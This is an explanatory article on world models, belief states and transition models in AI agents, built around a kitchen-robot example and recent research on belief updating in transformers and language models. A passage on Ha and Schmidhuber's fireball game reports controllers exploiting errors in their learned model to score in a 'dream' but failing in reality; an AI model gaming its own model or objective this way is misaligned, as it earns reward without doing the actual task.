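# World models, theory of mind and self-models in AI agents

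## What an agent would have to keep track of

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what happens next. Examples include household robots and programs that book travel or play video games. An agent that works among people needs several kinds of knowledge. A world model lets it predict the results of its actions. Theory of mind, a term from psychology, is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and preferences to others and to predict their behaviour from them. A self-model is the agent's representation of its own abilities, behaviour, internal states or preferences. Researchers have studied these topics largely separately, but even a simple household situation can require all three.

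### The mug in the kitchen

A robot fetches things in a kitchen that Ana and Ben share. Ana put a mug in the cupboard and left. Ben may have moved it to the dishwasher since then, but the robot did not see whether he did.

To be useful, the robot needs an estimate of where the mug is. It also has to represent what opening a door does. The cupboard door swings out and exposes a shelf, while the dishwasher may stay locked until its cycle ends. The robot has to represent where Ana thinks the mug is, which is probably still the cupboard even if Ben has moved it. If he has, her belief is false and she will look in the wrong place. The robot also has to represent what Ana wants, because she may want that particular mug or just something clean to drink from. It needs to know what it can lift, since it may be able to lift a mug but not a full rack of plates. Finally, it needs some view of what its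 own goal should be, which could be handing over the mug, pleasing Ana, or being fair to Ben, who perhaps wanted the mug washed.

### The decision process in words and symbols

An agent's environment is everything outside it that it acts on and observes. The state is everything about the environment at a given moment that affects what can happen next. An observation is the information the agent receives, such as a camera image, and it usually reveals only part of the state. A reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. A policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that maps what the agent has observed to an action.

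The standard way to put these together is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot lost in an office building, whose wheels sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction. Formally it is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). In the kitchen, with invented numbers, the six parts are these:

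- S is the set of states. One state might be "mug in the dishwasher, both doors shut, Ana in the hall".
- A is the set of actions, such as opening the cupboard or asking Ben.
- T gives the transition probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. If the cupboard door sticks, pulling it might open it with probability 0.9 and leave it shut with probability 0.1.
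- R is the reward function. R(s, a) is the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s, say 10 for handing over the mug and −1 for opening a door.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as "mug visible" and "no mug visible".
- O gives the observation probabilities. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. With plates in the way, the camera might pick out a mug that really is on the shelf only eight times in ten.

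At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state according to T, and the agent receives an observation according to O, but never the state itself. It aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1.

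"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. This makes the state larger than it first looks. If the dishwasher stays locked for the length of its cycle, the state must include the minutes remaining. It must also include Ana's beliefs and wishes, because where she walks next depends on them. The robot cannot see these directly, just as it cannot see inside the closed dishwasher.

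If the robot could see the whole state, its policy could assign an action to each state. It can't, and if it chose actions from its current observation alone, it would do the same thing in every situation that looked the same. Kaelbling and colleagues instead divide the agent into two parts. The first maintains a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done, and updates it as evidence arrives. The second is a policy that maps belief states to actions. This scheme treats actions that gather information like any other actions. Opening the cupboard changes the kitchen and also shows the robot what is on the shelf, while asking Ben takes a little time and may resolve its uncertainty.

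The formalism fits the kitchen well in some respects, but Kaelbling and colleagues assume the planner has a "complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a known reward. The kitchen robot starts with neither. It has to learn T and O from experience, and nobody has written down an R that captures what Ana wants, or what the robot ought to want on her behalf. The tuple also barely describes the robot itself. The strength of its arm appears only indirectly, as a high probability that lifting the plate rack fails.

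### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

The idea that a mind works by running a model of its surroundings predates the mathematics used to describe it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the British psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought has three steps: translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from those, and translating the result back into a prediction or an act. He used "model" literally, to mean a physical system that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but adds up oscillations so that the total tracks the height of the water. He argued that a creature whose brain holds a "small-scale model" of its surroundings and of its own possible actions can test options in the model first and prepare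 for events that have not happened yet. He also cautioned that any working model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

Neural-network versions followed around 1990, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described controllers coupled to a network that predicts what they will observe next. Much later, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the phrase popular. It described an agent with three parts, tested first on a car-racing game. A vision network compressed each frame of the game into 32 numbers, z. A memory network, which kept a running summary h of the past, learned to predict a probability distribution over the next z from the current z, the action and h. A controller turned z and h into steering, acceleration and braking. The vision network had about 4.3 million adjustable parameters, the memory network about 420,000, and the controller 867.

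The vision and memory networks were trained on 10,000 runs of random driving, without the score, and only the controller was tuned for reward. The game counts as solved at an average of 900 points over 100 trials. The full agent scored 906 ± 21, compared with 838 ± 11 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. When the memory network was disconnected, the controller received the present frame but no information for anticipating what came next. The average fell to 632, and the car wobbled on sharp corners.

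In a second experiment, on a shooting game in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game. It survived there for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task. Some early controllers had found ways of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing, which no player can do in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the dream more random. With the randomness set very low, controllers scored a near-perfect 2,086 in the dream but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than acting at random. Craik's caution applies especially here, because an agent that optimises against its model will tend to seek out situations where the model is wrong.

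Ha and Schmidhuber present their work as a distillation of ideas from 1990 to 2015. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says of the older line of research that "what is new is the toolkit," and credits Ha and Schmidhuber as the first to make this kind of learning inside a compressed model of the environment work at scale from raw pixels.

### One phrase, several meanings

The term "world model" has since spread far beyond reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. In December 2026, the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily) reported in *世界模型* that makers of video generators, robots and game engines had all written the term into their plans, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by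 how faithful its frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Two papers can therefore both report strong progress on world models without having comparable results.

Yann LeCun, who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to found AMI Labs, described a world model on a podcast as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). In his lecture slides, *World Models* (2026), he defines it more strictly as a model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. He lists world simulators, digital twins and video generators among the things a world model should not be.

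World Labs, the company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, uses the term "world model" much more broadly. Its *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026) starts from the POMDP loop and sorts systems by which part of it they output. Renderers output observations, meaning pixels for people to look at. Simulators output states, with geometry and physics that a program can compute on. Planners take an observation and a goal and output actions. A renderer could produce a convincing film of the robot opening the cupboard and finding a mug, but the film would be no evidence of where the mug is. A planner is what decision theorists call a policy, perhaps with a model inside it. Chu and colleagues hold that the policy and the reward use a world model's predictions but are not part of it.

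A third usage comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. Roughly, the network contains a world model if some simple function of its internal activity recovers the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. Their definition does not require the network to work out what any action would do. Good performance is not enough either, since a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and calling that table a model of the game would not be very useful. Li and colleagues note that the networks Ha and Schmidhuber called world models do not necessarily contain one in this sense.

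From here on, "world model" means whatever in an agent lets it predict what will follow from its actions. This consists of a transition model and, where the state is hidden, a belief state. The definition is close to LeCun's short one and to the technical one in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), where a world model approximates T and, optionally, R and O. It doesn't require a particular format, so a system that predicted pixels and got the consequences right would qualify. LeCun's case for abstract representations is best read as a bet about which designs will work. A film generator that can't take actions as input doesn't have a world model in this sense. Li and colleagues look for only one ingredient, the representation of the present state. A robot with only that ingredient could locate the mug but couldn't work out that the cupboard has to be opened first.

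### Explicit and implicit models

An agent can have a world model in this sense even if nobody built one into it. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model explicit when it directly parameterises how the world evolves under actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network is a clear example. It is a separate trained component, and an engineer can feed it a hypothetical action and read off the predicted result. An implicit model contains the same kind of information, but spread through a policy rather than held in its own component. Li and colleagues observe that there is no mystery about explicit models, because their designers decided where to put them. Finding an implicit model requires experiments on the network's internals.

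A related distinction is between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. A model-based agent learns or is given a model of its environment and uses it to evaluate actions or to generate simulated experience to learn from. A model-free agent adjusts its policy, or its estimates of how much reward each action will bring, directly from experience. After thousands of attempts at fetching things, a model-free kitchen robot might go to the dishwasher first after breakfast because that has worked before. A model-based robot would predict what is likely to be behind each door and choose accordingly.

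Zidan and colleagues describe the trade-offs between the two approaches. A learned model lets an agent learn more from each real trial, and in principle the agent can reuse the model for a new goal. If Ana now wants a glass, what the robot has learned about doors still applies, whereas a model-free policy is more tightly bound to the reward it was trained on. However, errors in the model accumulate over long imagined sequences, and the policy may learn to exploit them, as in the fireball game. Many strong agents combine the two approaches, using a learned model to generate imagined experience for an otherwise model-free learner.

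The two distinctions are separate, and a model-free agent may still have a world model even if it has no separate component for one. LeCun comes close to assuming otherwise when he describes agents built on language models as mapping states to actions with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent trained without a model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and finds internal representations of future moves and their effects on the boxes. When the experimenters blocked an obvious route with a new wall, the agent could revise its internal plan to go round it. Conversely, Ha and Schmidhuber's racing driver has an explicit model but never rolls it forward to compare alternatives while driving. Its controller steers using the memory network's current summary.

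## Beliefs about the current state of the world

The kitchen robot never sees the full state, so it acts on its belief state, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. These probabilities add up to 1. A robot that knew exactly where everything was would assign probability 1 to one state and 0 to every other.

### Updating a belief in two steps

Whenever the robot takes an action a and receives an observation o, it revises b in two steps. The first is prediction. For each state s′ that might come next, the robot adds up all the ways of getting there, weighting each by how probable its starting point was:

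b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The second step is correction. The robot multiplies each predicted probability by the chance of observing o in that state, then divides by the total so that the results again add up to 1:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o), where Pr(o) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′)

The second step applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The whole procedure needs only the old belief, the last action and the newest observation, so the robot can discard the rest of its history.

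Suppose the mug is in either the cupboard or the dishwasher, and the robot initially assigns probability 0.7 to the cupboard. While the robot waits, if the mug is in the cupboard, Ben moves it to the dishwasher with probability 0.5. He never moves it back. The prediction step gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the cupboard and 0.65 for the dishwasher. The robot's confidence that the mug is in the cupboard has halved without any new observation because its transition model includes Ben's habits.

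Now the robot glances into the cupboard through a half-open door. If the mug is there, the camera reports "no mug" with probability 0.2, as before. If the mug isn't there, the camera reports "no mug" with probability 0.9 and otherwise falsely detects one. After a report of "no mug", the cupboard has a weight of 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 and the dishwasher 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585. Dividing 0.07 by the total of 0.655 gives a probability of about 0.11 that the mug is in the cupboard. A report of "mug" would have raised that probability from 0.35 to 0.28 / 0.345, or about 0.81.

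### The martingale property

Before it looks, the robot can calculate the average of the beliefs it might hold afterwards. It expects "no mug" with probability 0.655, which would lower its belief to 0.107, and "mug" with probability 0.345, which would raise it to 0.812. The average is 0.655 × 0.107 + 0.345 × 0.812 = 0.35, the belief it already holds. This is called the martingale property, after the mathematics of fair games, in which a gambler's expected fortune after the next bet equals the present one. It holds in general because weighting each corrected belief by Pr(o) cancels the division by Pr(o), and the probabilities of the different observations in any one state add up to 1.

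If the robot expected a look in the cupboard to leave its belief at 0.25 on average, it should change its belief to 0.25 now. It may know that looking will change its belief a lot, but it can't expect the belief to rise or fall on average. This property applies only to beliefs about the same fact, so the fall from 0.7 to 0.35 doesn't violate it. The first number concerned where the mug was before Ben had a chance to move it, and the second concerned where it was afterwards.

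The property also requires coherence, not accuracy. A robot with a badly wrong idea of Ben's habits or its own camera would still satisfy it if it calculated the average with the same wrong numbers.

### Sufficient for acting, too large to store

Two histories that lead to the same belief state also give the same probabilities for what happens next, whatever the robot goes on to do. An agent that kept a full recording of its past therefore couldn't choose better than one that kept only the belief. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) restates the standard result that, given correct models of transitions, observations and rewards, an exact belief state is enough to predict observations and to compute the best achievable value under any reward that depends on the hidden state. The robot can therefore keep using its belief when Ana wants something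 else, just as it can keep using its knowledge of doors.

Kim adds that a summary good enough for predicting observations may still lack information needed for choosing actions. If two mugs look identical to the camera and only one is Ana's favourite, an agent that forgot which was which would predict every image as well as one that remembered, but would sometimes bring the wrong mug. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, near-optimal agents must retain the hidden information on which their decisions depend.

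If twenty objects could each be in any of ten places, an exact belief state needs a probability for each of 10²⁰ possible arrangements. That is too many to store, so practical systems approximate. A particle filter keeps perhaps a few thousand complete guesses about where everything in the kitchen is, and gives more weight to those that fit each new observation. Another option is to keep a separate belief for each object, which needs only 180 free numbers here but can't represent connections between objects. For example, if Ben usually moves the mug and the bowl together, finding the bowl in the dishwasher should raise the probability that the mug is there too, but with separate beliefs it doesn't.

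In 2001, Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed the predictive state representation, a different kind of summary that stores predictions about future tests instead of probabilities of hidden states. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "glance into the cupboard, see a mug", and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent carries out those actions. The agent keeps predictions for a small set of core tests, chosen so that it can calculate the prediction for any other test from them.

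In the two-place kitchen, a single test is enough to represent the agent's belief. If p is the probability that the mug is in the cupboard, the chance that a glance reports a mug is 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.7p. At p = 0.35 this is 0.345, and the agent can recover p from that number. To update after an observation, the agent takes the probability it had given to that observation followed by the test, and divides it by the probability it had given to the observation alone. In the standard linear version, the number of core tests never exceeds the number of hidden states in the matching POMDP. This approach is attractive for learning because every stored quantity refers to something the agent can try and check, so nobody has to decide in advance what the hidden states are.

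### Memory as an approximate belief

Most learned agents store neither kind of summary exactly. They have a memory, a vector of numbers that a neural network updates at each step, and training shapes it into something that does a similar job. The clearest case is the recurrent state-space model, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2018 and later used in their Dreamer agents. Its memory has two parts, a running summary hₜ and a random code zₜ that stands for what the summary leaves uncertain:

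- summary: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- prior: p(zₜ | hₜ)
- posterior: q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

The prior is the distribution over codes before the agent sees the new observation, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. They correspond to the 0.35 and the 0.11 in the kitchen example. Training penalises the gap between prior and posterior, which pushes the prior towards a good forecast. When the agent imagines a future, it has no observations to correct its forecasts, so it uses only priors.

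The resemblance to exact updating has limits. The codes get their meaning from training, and there is no list of which code means "mug in the dishwasher". A network also produces the posterior directly instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the observation, so the result is not guaranteed to obey Bayes' rule. Kim treats the exact belief state as the ideal that such models approximate, and warns that good short-range prediction does not prove that they track hidden facts. Better tests involve hiding an object for a while, returning the agent to a place it has left, or giving it a clue that it needs only much later.

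### Belief-state geometry in transformers

Designers train a language model to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or another symbol) from the tokens before it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this training also produces a belief state, which nobody builds into the model. They used data simple enough that they could calculate the right belief. The data were strings of the letters A, B and C generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols as it goes. A hidden Markov model resembles a POMDP with no actions or rewards.

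An ideal observer of these strings would update its belief as the robot does. Its belief is a row of probabilities, η, with one entry for each hidden state. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

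Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the strings alone. They looked for the fractal in its residual stream, a vector that successive layers read from and add to, which has 64 numbers in this network. A linear map from those numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal. It still did so when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which string, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

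For that process, though, the next-token probabilities largely mirror the belief, so the network might have been storing only its next-token prediction. A second process made it possible to tell the two apart, because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token and differ only for later ones. The distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. Training on next-token prediction had therefore led the network to represent differences that affect only later tokens.

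Several papers have since extended the finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains the shapes as the result of a form of belief updating constrained by attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports belief geometry in other network architectures too.

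In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single stream of tokens that combined five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, without revealing the separate parts. A joint belief over all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10. During training, the number of dimensions the network used in practice fell to about 10. Separate beliefs lose no information if the parts are independent once the observer has seen the token. When the experimenters added links between the parts, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, even though this made their predictions less accurate, and only gradually used more dimensions. Such a network would at first treat Ben's mug and bowl as unrelated.

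These networks were small, and each was trained on a single artificial process. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave hidden-Markov sequences to 12 ordinary language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models received no further training, so they had to infer each process from the sequence itself. Across 75 processes, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences grew to about 4,000 symbols. In one model, Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear map recovered the belief triangle, though with visible noise.

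Dai and colleagues also tested whether the models used the beliefs that the maps had read out. They replaced part of the internal activity with activity from a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed to match. It did in the later layers of Qwen, but not in the earliest layers when the task needed long-range tracking, even though the belief was already readable there. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable but the replacement failed. The representation that steered predictions best was a weighted summary of the last few symbols. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the ideal observer over a limited window and do not run the full step-by-step update. This approximation can come very close when recent symbols carry most of the information, but it is not enough for a robot whose best evidence about the mug is an hour old.

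### Do language models revise beliefs coherently?

A belief that researchers decode from a model's activations may not match what the model writes. For example, the activations of a robot's language model might encode a probability of about 0.11 that a mug is in the cupboard, while the model writes "the mug is in the dishwasher" in its notes. If the model plans its next step from the notes, it no longer accounts for the chance that the mug is in the cupboard. The results of experiments on belief revision therefore depend on whether researchers measure the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, its written reasoning, or its choices.

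In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested language models for the martingale property. They let the models extend a sequence of data with their own predictions. These predictions add no new information, so a model's average forecast should not change. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarises the result as consistent drift in GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B, especially on longer sequences. Even networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction don't fully satisfy the property. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) found that their uncertainty shrank slightly over the first few self-generated points and then held steady.

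The 2024 tasks were artificial, such as continuing a series of random numbers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and read the probability of each option from the model's output. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early drift reduced accuracy on a test of common-sense knowledge. The option chosen from the distribution of repeated answers was right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. Showing the model five answers it had given independently beforehand brought the figure back to 78%. Kim and colleagues also reduced the drift by fine-tuning, but note that a coherent model can still be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match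 how often it is right.

Written reasoning gives a different picture. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model read each step of a model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supported a claim. They then fitted a line that predicts the change in belief from the belief before it:

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + error

The slope β₁, which He and colleagues call the Martingale Score, should be zero for a coherent reasoner. A positive slope means that beliefs that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall, a pattern they call entrenchment. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for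 contested opinions. At 0.103, a gap of 0.3 between a model's confidence on two questions widens by about 0.03 with each step of reasoning.

In forecasting, the set-ups with larger scores also made less accurate predictions, which suggests that entrenchment reduced accuracy. A positive slope alone wouldn't show this, because a model that hedged too much at first and then became justifiably confident would also produce one. The models mostly worked through their own arguments, and He and colleagues leave the question of how models respond to new outside evidence for later work.

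In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, received the results from existing datasets and chose again. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely each of the five thought it was that a given ingredient or setting belonged to the best combination. These stated beliefs agreed fairly well with those implied by the experiments the models picked, with a correlation of 0.759.

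Akke and colleagues first had to correct the measure for reading errors. If the reader model overestimates a belief at one step, the next reading will probably be lower, so the belief will seem to have fallen even if it hasn't changed. These errors push the slope below zero. In a simulation, a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings scored −0.035, and a corrected formula that uses the belief from one step earlier brought this to 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The same errors can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because they lower the slope.

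They also used a second measure, which compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities, and uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For a Bayesian, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. When the robot glances into the cupboard, for instance, both are 0.22.

After correction, both measures showed the models overreacting to new data at every step, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. The first results moved their beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. A robot with this fault would drop its belief from 0.35 to nearly zero after one "no mug" and swing back at the next contrary report. Across the two studies, models tended to harden their first opinion when they had only their own arguments to go on, but gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs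 when noisy results arrived gradually. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast makes it unlikely that language models have one fixed bias.

### Long contexts and explicit belief states

An agent that works for hours accumulates a long record of text, which can change what the agent asserts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety requests. Grok 4's stated positions on political questions shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts by political authors.

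Choices of action also changed, though not always at the same rate as stated positions. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases and its choice of action in 40.0%. These are opinions, not beliefs about where things are. A good argument is a legitimate reason to change an opinion, so the figures show instability but don't show that the model violated Bayes' rule.

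In practice, an agent's information about the world can be stale or contradictory. A long transcript may contain "the microwave is open" and, two hundred lines later, "the microwave is closed", and the model has to work out the present state from it at every step. In *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026), the agent instead maintains a written belief that lists the relevant objects, their conditions and relations, and what the agent still has to find out and do. After each observation the agent drafts an update, and a separate checker looks for contradictions within the draft or with the evidence. The system also detects when the agent keeps acting without making progress, and then restricts its next choices to get it moving again. This method did better than all the alternatives on four benchmarks with each of three language models. Its relative gain over the strongest competitor reached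 23% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks much like fetching the mug.

A written belief is easy to inspect, but an agent can drop a plausible possibility each time it rewrites the belief. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores the belief in vectors instead. One vector represents what all the hypotheses share, and several others represent what distinguishes each of them. After every action, the system scores each hypothesis by how well it predicted the result, which is a learned counterpart of the correction step. With this method, a model with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 92.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.5% for the best comparable system with a written belief. The corresponding figures for a set of simulated science experiments were 83.5% and 61.5%.

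Ding and colleagues needed the simulator's record of the true state to train these vectors, which wouldn't be available in a real kitchen. Their comparison also includes Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model that received no special training and reread the full history at each step. It succeeded on 97.5% of the ALFWorld tasks, more than the system with the explicit belief, but on only 72.5% of the science experiments.

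## Models of how actions change the world

The kitchen robot needs the transition model T to update its belief, and it has to learn T from data. Since it can't see the full state, in practice it learns to predict the next observation, or a compressed code for it, from its past observations and actions. The data may come from its own attempts or from recordings of people. Recordings are far more plentiful, but they can mislead the robot about what its own actions would do.

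### Observation and intervention

Suppose the robot learns from recordings of Ana fetching her mug. The mug is in the dishwasher on 30% of days and in the cupboard on the rest. Ana often knows where it is because she saw Ben put it there, but the recordings don't show this. She opens the dishwasher on 90% of the days when the mug is in it and on 10% of the days when it isn't. So in the recordings, when she opens the dishwasher, she finds the mug about 79% of the time (0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07)).

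A model trained on these recordings would predict a 79% chance of finding the mug after someone opens the dishwasher. This is correct for Ana, because her choice to open it is evidence that the mug is there. If the robot opens the dishwasher without any idea where the mug is, its choice provides no such evidence, and its chance of finding the mug is only 30%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. Let u be the fact that Ana knew and the robot doesn't, here the location of the mug:

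- observation: p(find | open) = Σᵤ p(find | open, u) p(u | open)
- intervention: p(find | do(open)) = Σᵤ p(find | open, u) p(u)

The term do(open) means that the agent opens the door for reasons unrelated to u. The two formulas differ only in how they weight u. The first weights each location by how often it occurred when Ana made that choice, while the second uses the overall probabilities of 30% and 70%. An agent deciding what to do needs the second formula, and more recordings of Ana would make the first formula's result more precise without correcting it.

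The gap disappears if the learner can see everything that influenced the choice. T does not have this problem because the state s already includes where the mug is. Random actions also remove the gap, so Ha and Schmidhuber's 10,000 runs of random driving avoided it. An agent can learn from its own past actions too, if its model has access to everything the agent saw when it chose them.

The confusion can get worse when a single network predicts both actions and observations. A robot trained on Ana's recordings may open the dishwasher and then treat its own action as evidence that the mug is inside. Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind described such "self-delusions" in 2021 and showed that an agent avoids them if it treats its actions as interventions and learns about the world only from what it observes afterward. Chu and colleagues list sensitivity to interventions among four capabilities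 that separate a world model from a generic predictor. The others are predicting many steps ahead, respecting the constraints of the domain, and being usable by an agent that acts and observes in a loop.

### Training in imagination

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learn their policies mostly from imagined experience. The versions before Dreamer 4 use the recurrent state-space model, with its running summary hₜ and random code zₜ. Training repeats a cycle:

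1. The agent acts in the environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder compresses each stored observation into a code, and the recurrent network learns to predict the next code from the summary. Further small networks learn to predict the reward and whether the episode ends.
3. Starting from stored moments, the policy picks an action, the model samples the next code and predicts the reward, and the policy picks again. This typically continues for about 15 steps, without any new observations.
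4. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after the imagined sequence stops.
5. The policy changes so that actions with higher imagined totals become more likely, and the agent returns to the real environment.

Suppose the robot imagines a kitchen with the mug in the cupboard. It opens the cupboard (reward −1), takes the mug (0) and hands it over (10). With γ = 0.9, the total is −1 + 0 + 8.1 = 7.1. If it imagines opening the dishwasher first, the total is −1 − 0.9 + 0 + 7.3 = 5.4. The update uses only this imagined experience, and it makes the robot more likely to try the cupboard first in similar situations. The robot should then return to the real kitchen, because the new policy will reach situations that the old data didn't cover, and the model may be wrong about them.

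Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap released in September 2025, skipped this last step. A transformer learned to predict the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' keyboard and mouse actions. The policy first learned to imitate the players and then improved in imagination, without playing the real game until its final test. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it from recordings alone. It succeeded in 0.7% of attempts and made the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds in 29%.

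The model learned most of what the actions do even when the researchers supplied actions for only 100 hours of the recordings. The players may have known more than the model, which sees only about the last ten seconds of play. A player might turn left because of a cave seen ten minutes earlier, and the model could then learn that turning left tends to reveal caves.

### Predicting representations instead of pixels

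Dreamer's encoder has to keep enough detail to reconstruct each image, including things like the pattern on kitchen tiles. DeepMind's MuZero doesn't have to reconstruct images. Zidan and colleagues describe it as predicting only the quantities that matter for planning, such as future reward. But this ties what it learns to a particular reward.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, needs neither pixels nor rewards. LeCun proposed it in 2022. An encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor F predicts the next representation from the present one and the action. Training reduces the squared distance between the prediction and the result:

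‖F(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

Since the encoder also produces the target, it can leave out what can't be predicted, such as the exact shape of the steam above a kettle. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid wasting a model's capacity on irrelevant detail.

The same freedom allows a trivial solution called collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same representation, the prediction error is zero, but the model has learned nothing about the kitchen. One defence is to take the target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training doesn't directly adjust to reduce the error. A newer defence, SIGReg, penalises the encoder unless its representations of many images follow a bell curve in every direction, so they can't all be identical.

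Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, uses a slowly updated copy of its encoder during training. The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without any record of actions. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings that included actions. To plan, the robot encodes its current camera image and a picture of the goal. It samples several hundred possible movements, predicts the representation that would follow each one, and measures how far each prediction is from the representation of the goal. It samples again around the best candidates. After several rounds, it carries out the best movement, takes a new picture and starts over.

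With this method, robot arms moved a cup to the right place in 80% of trials in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, and people had to supply pictures of intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper.

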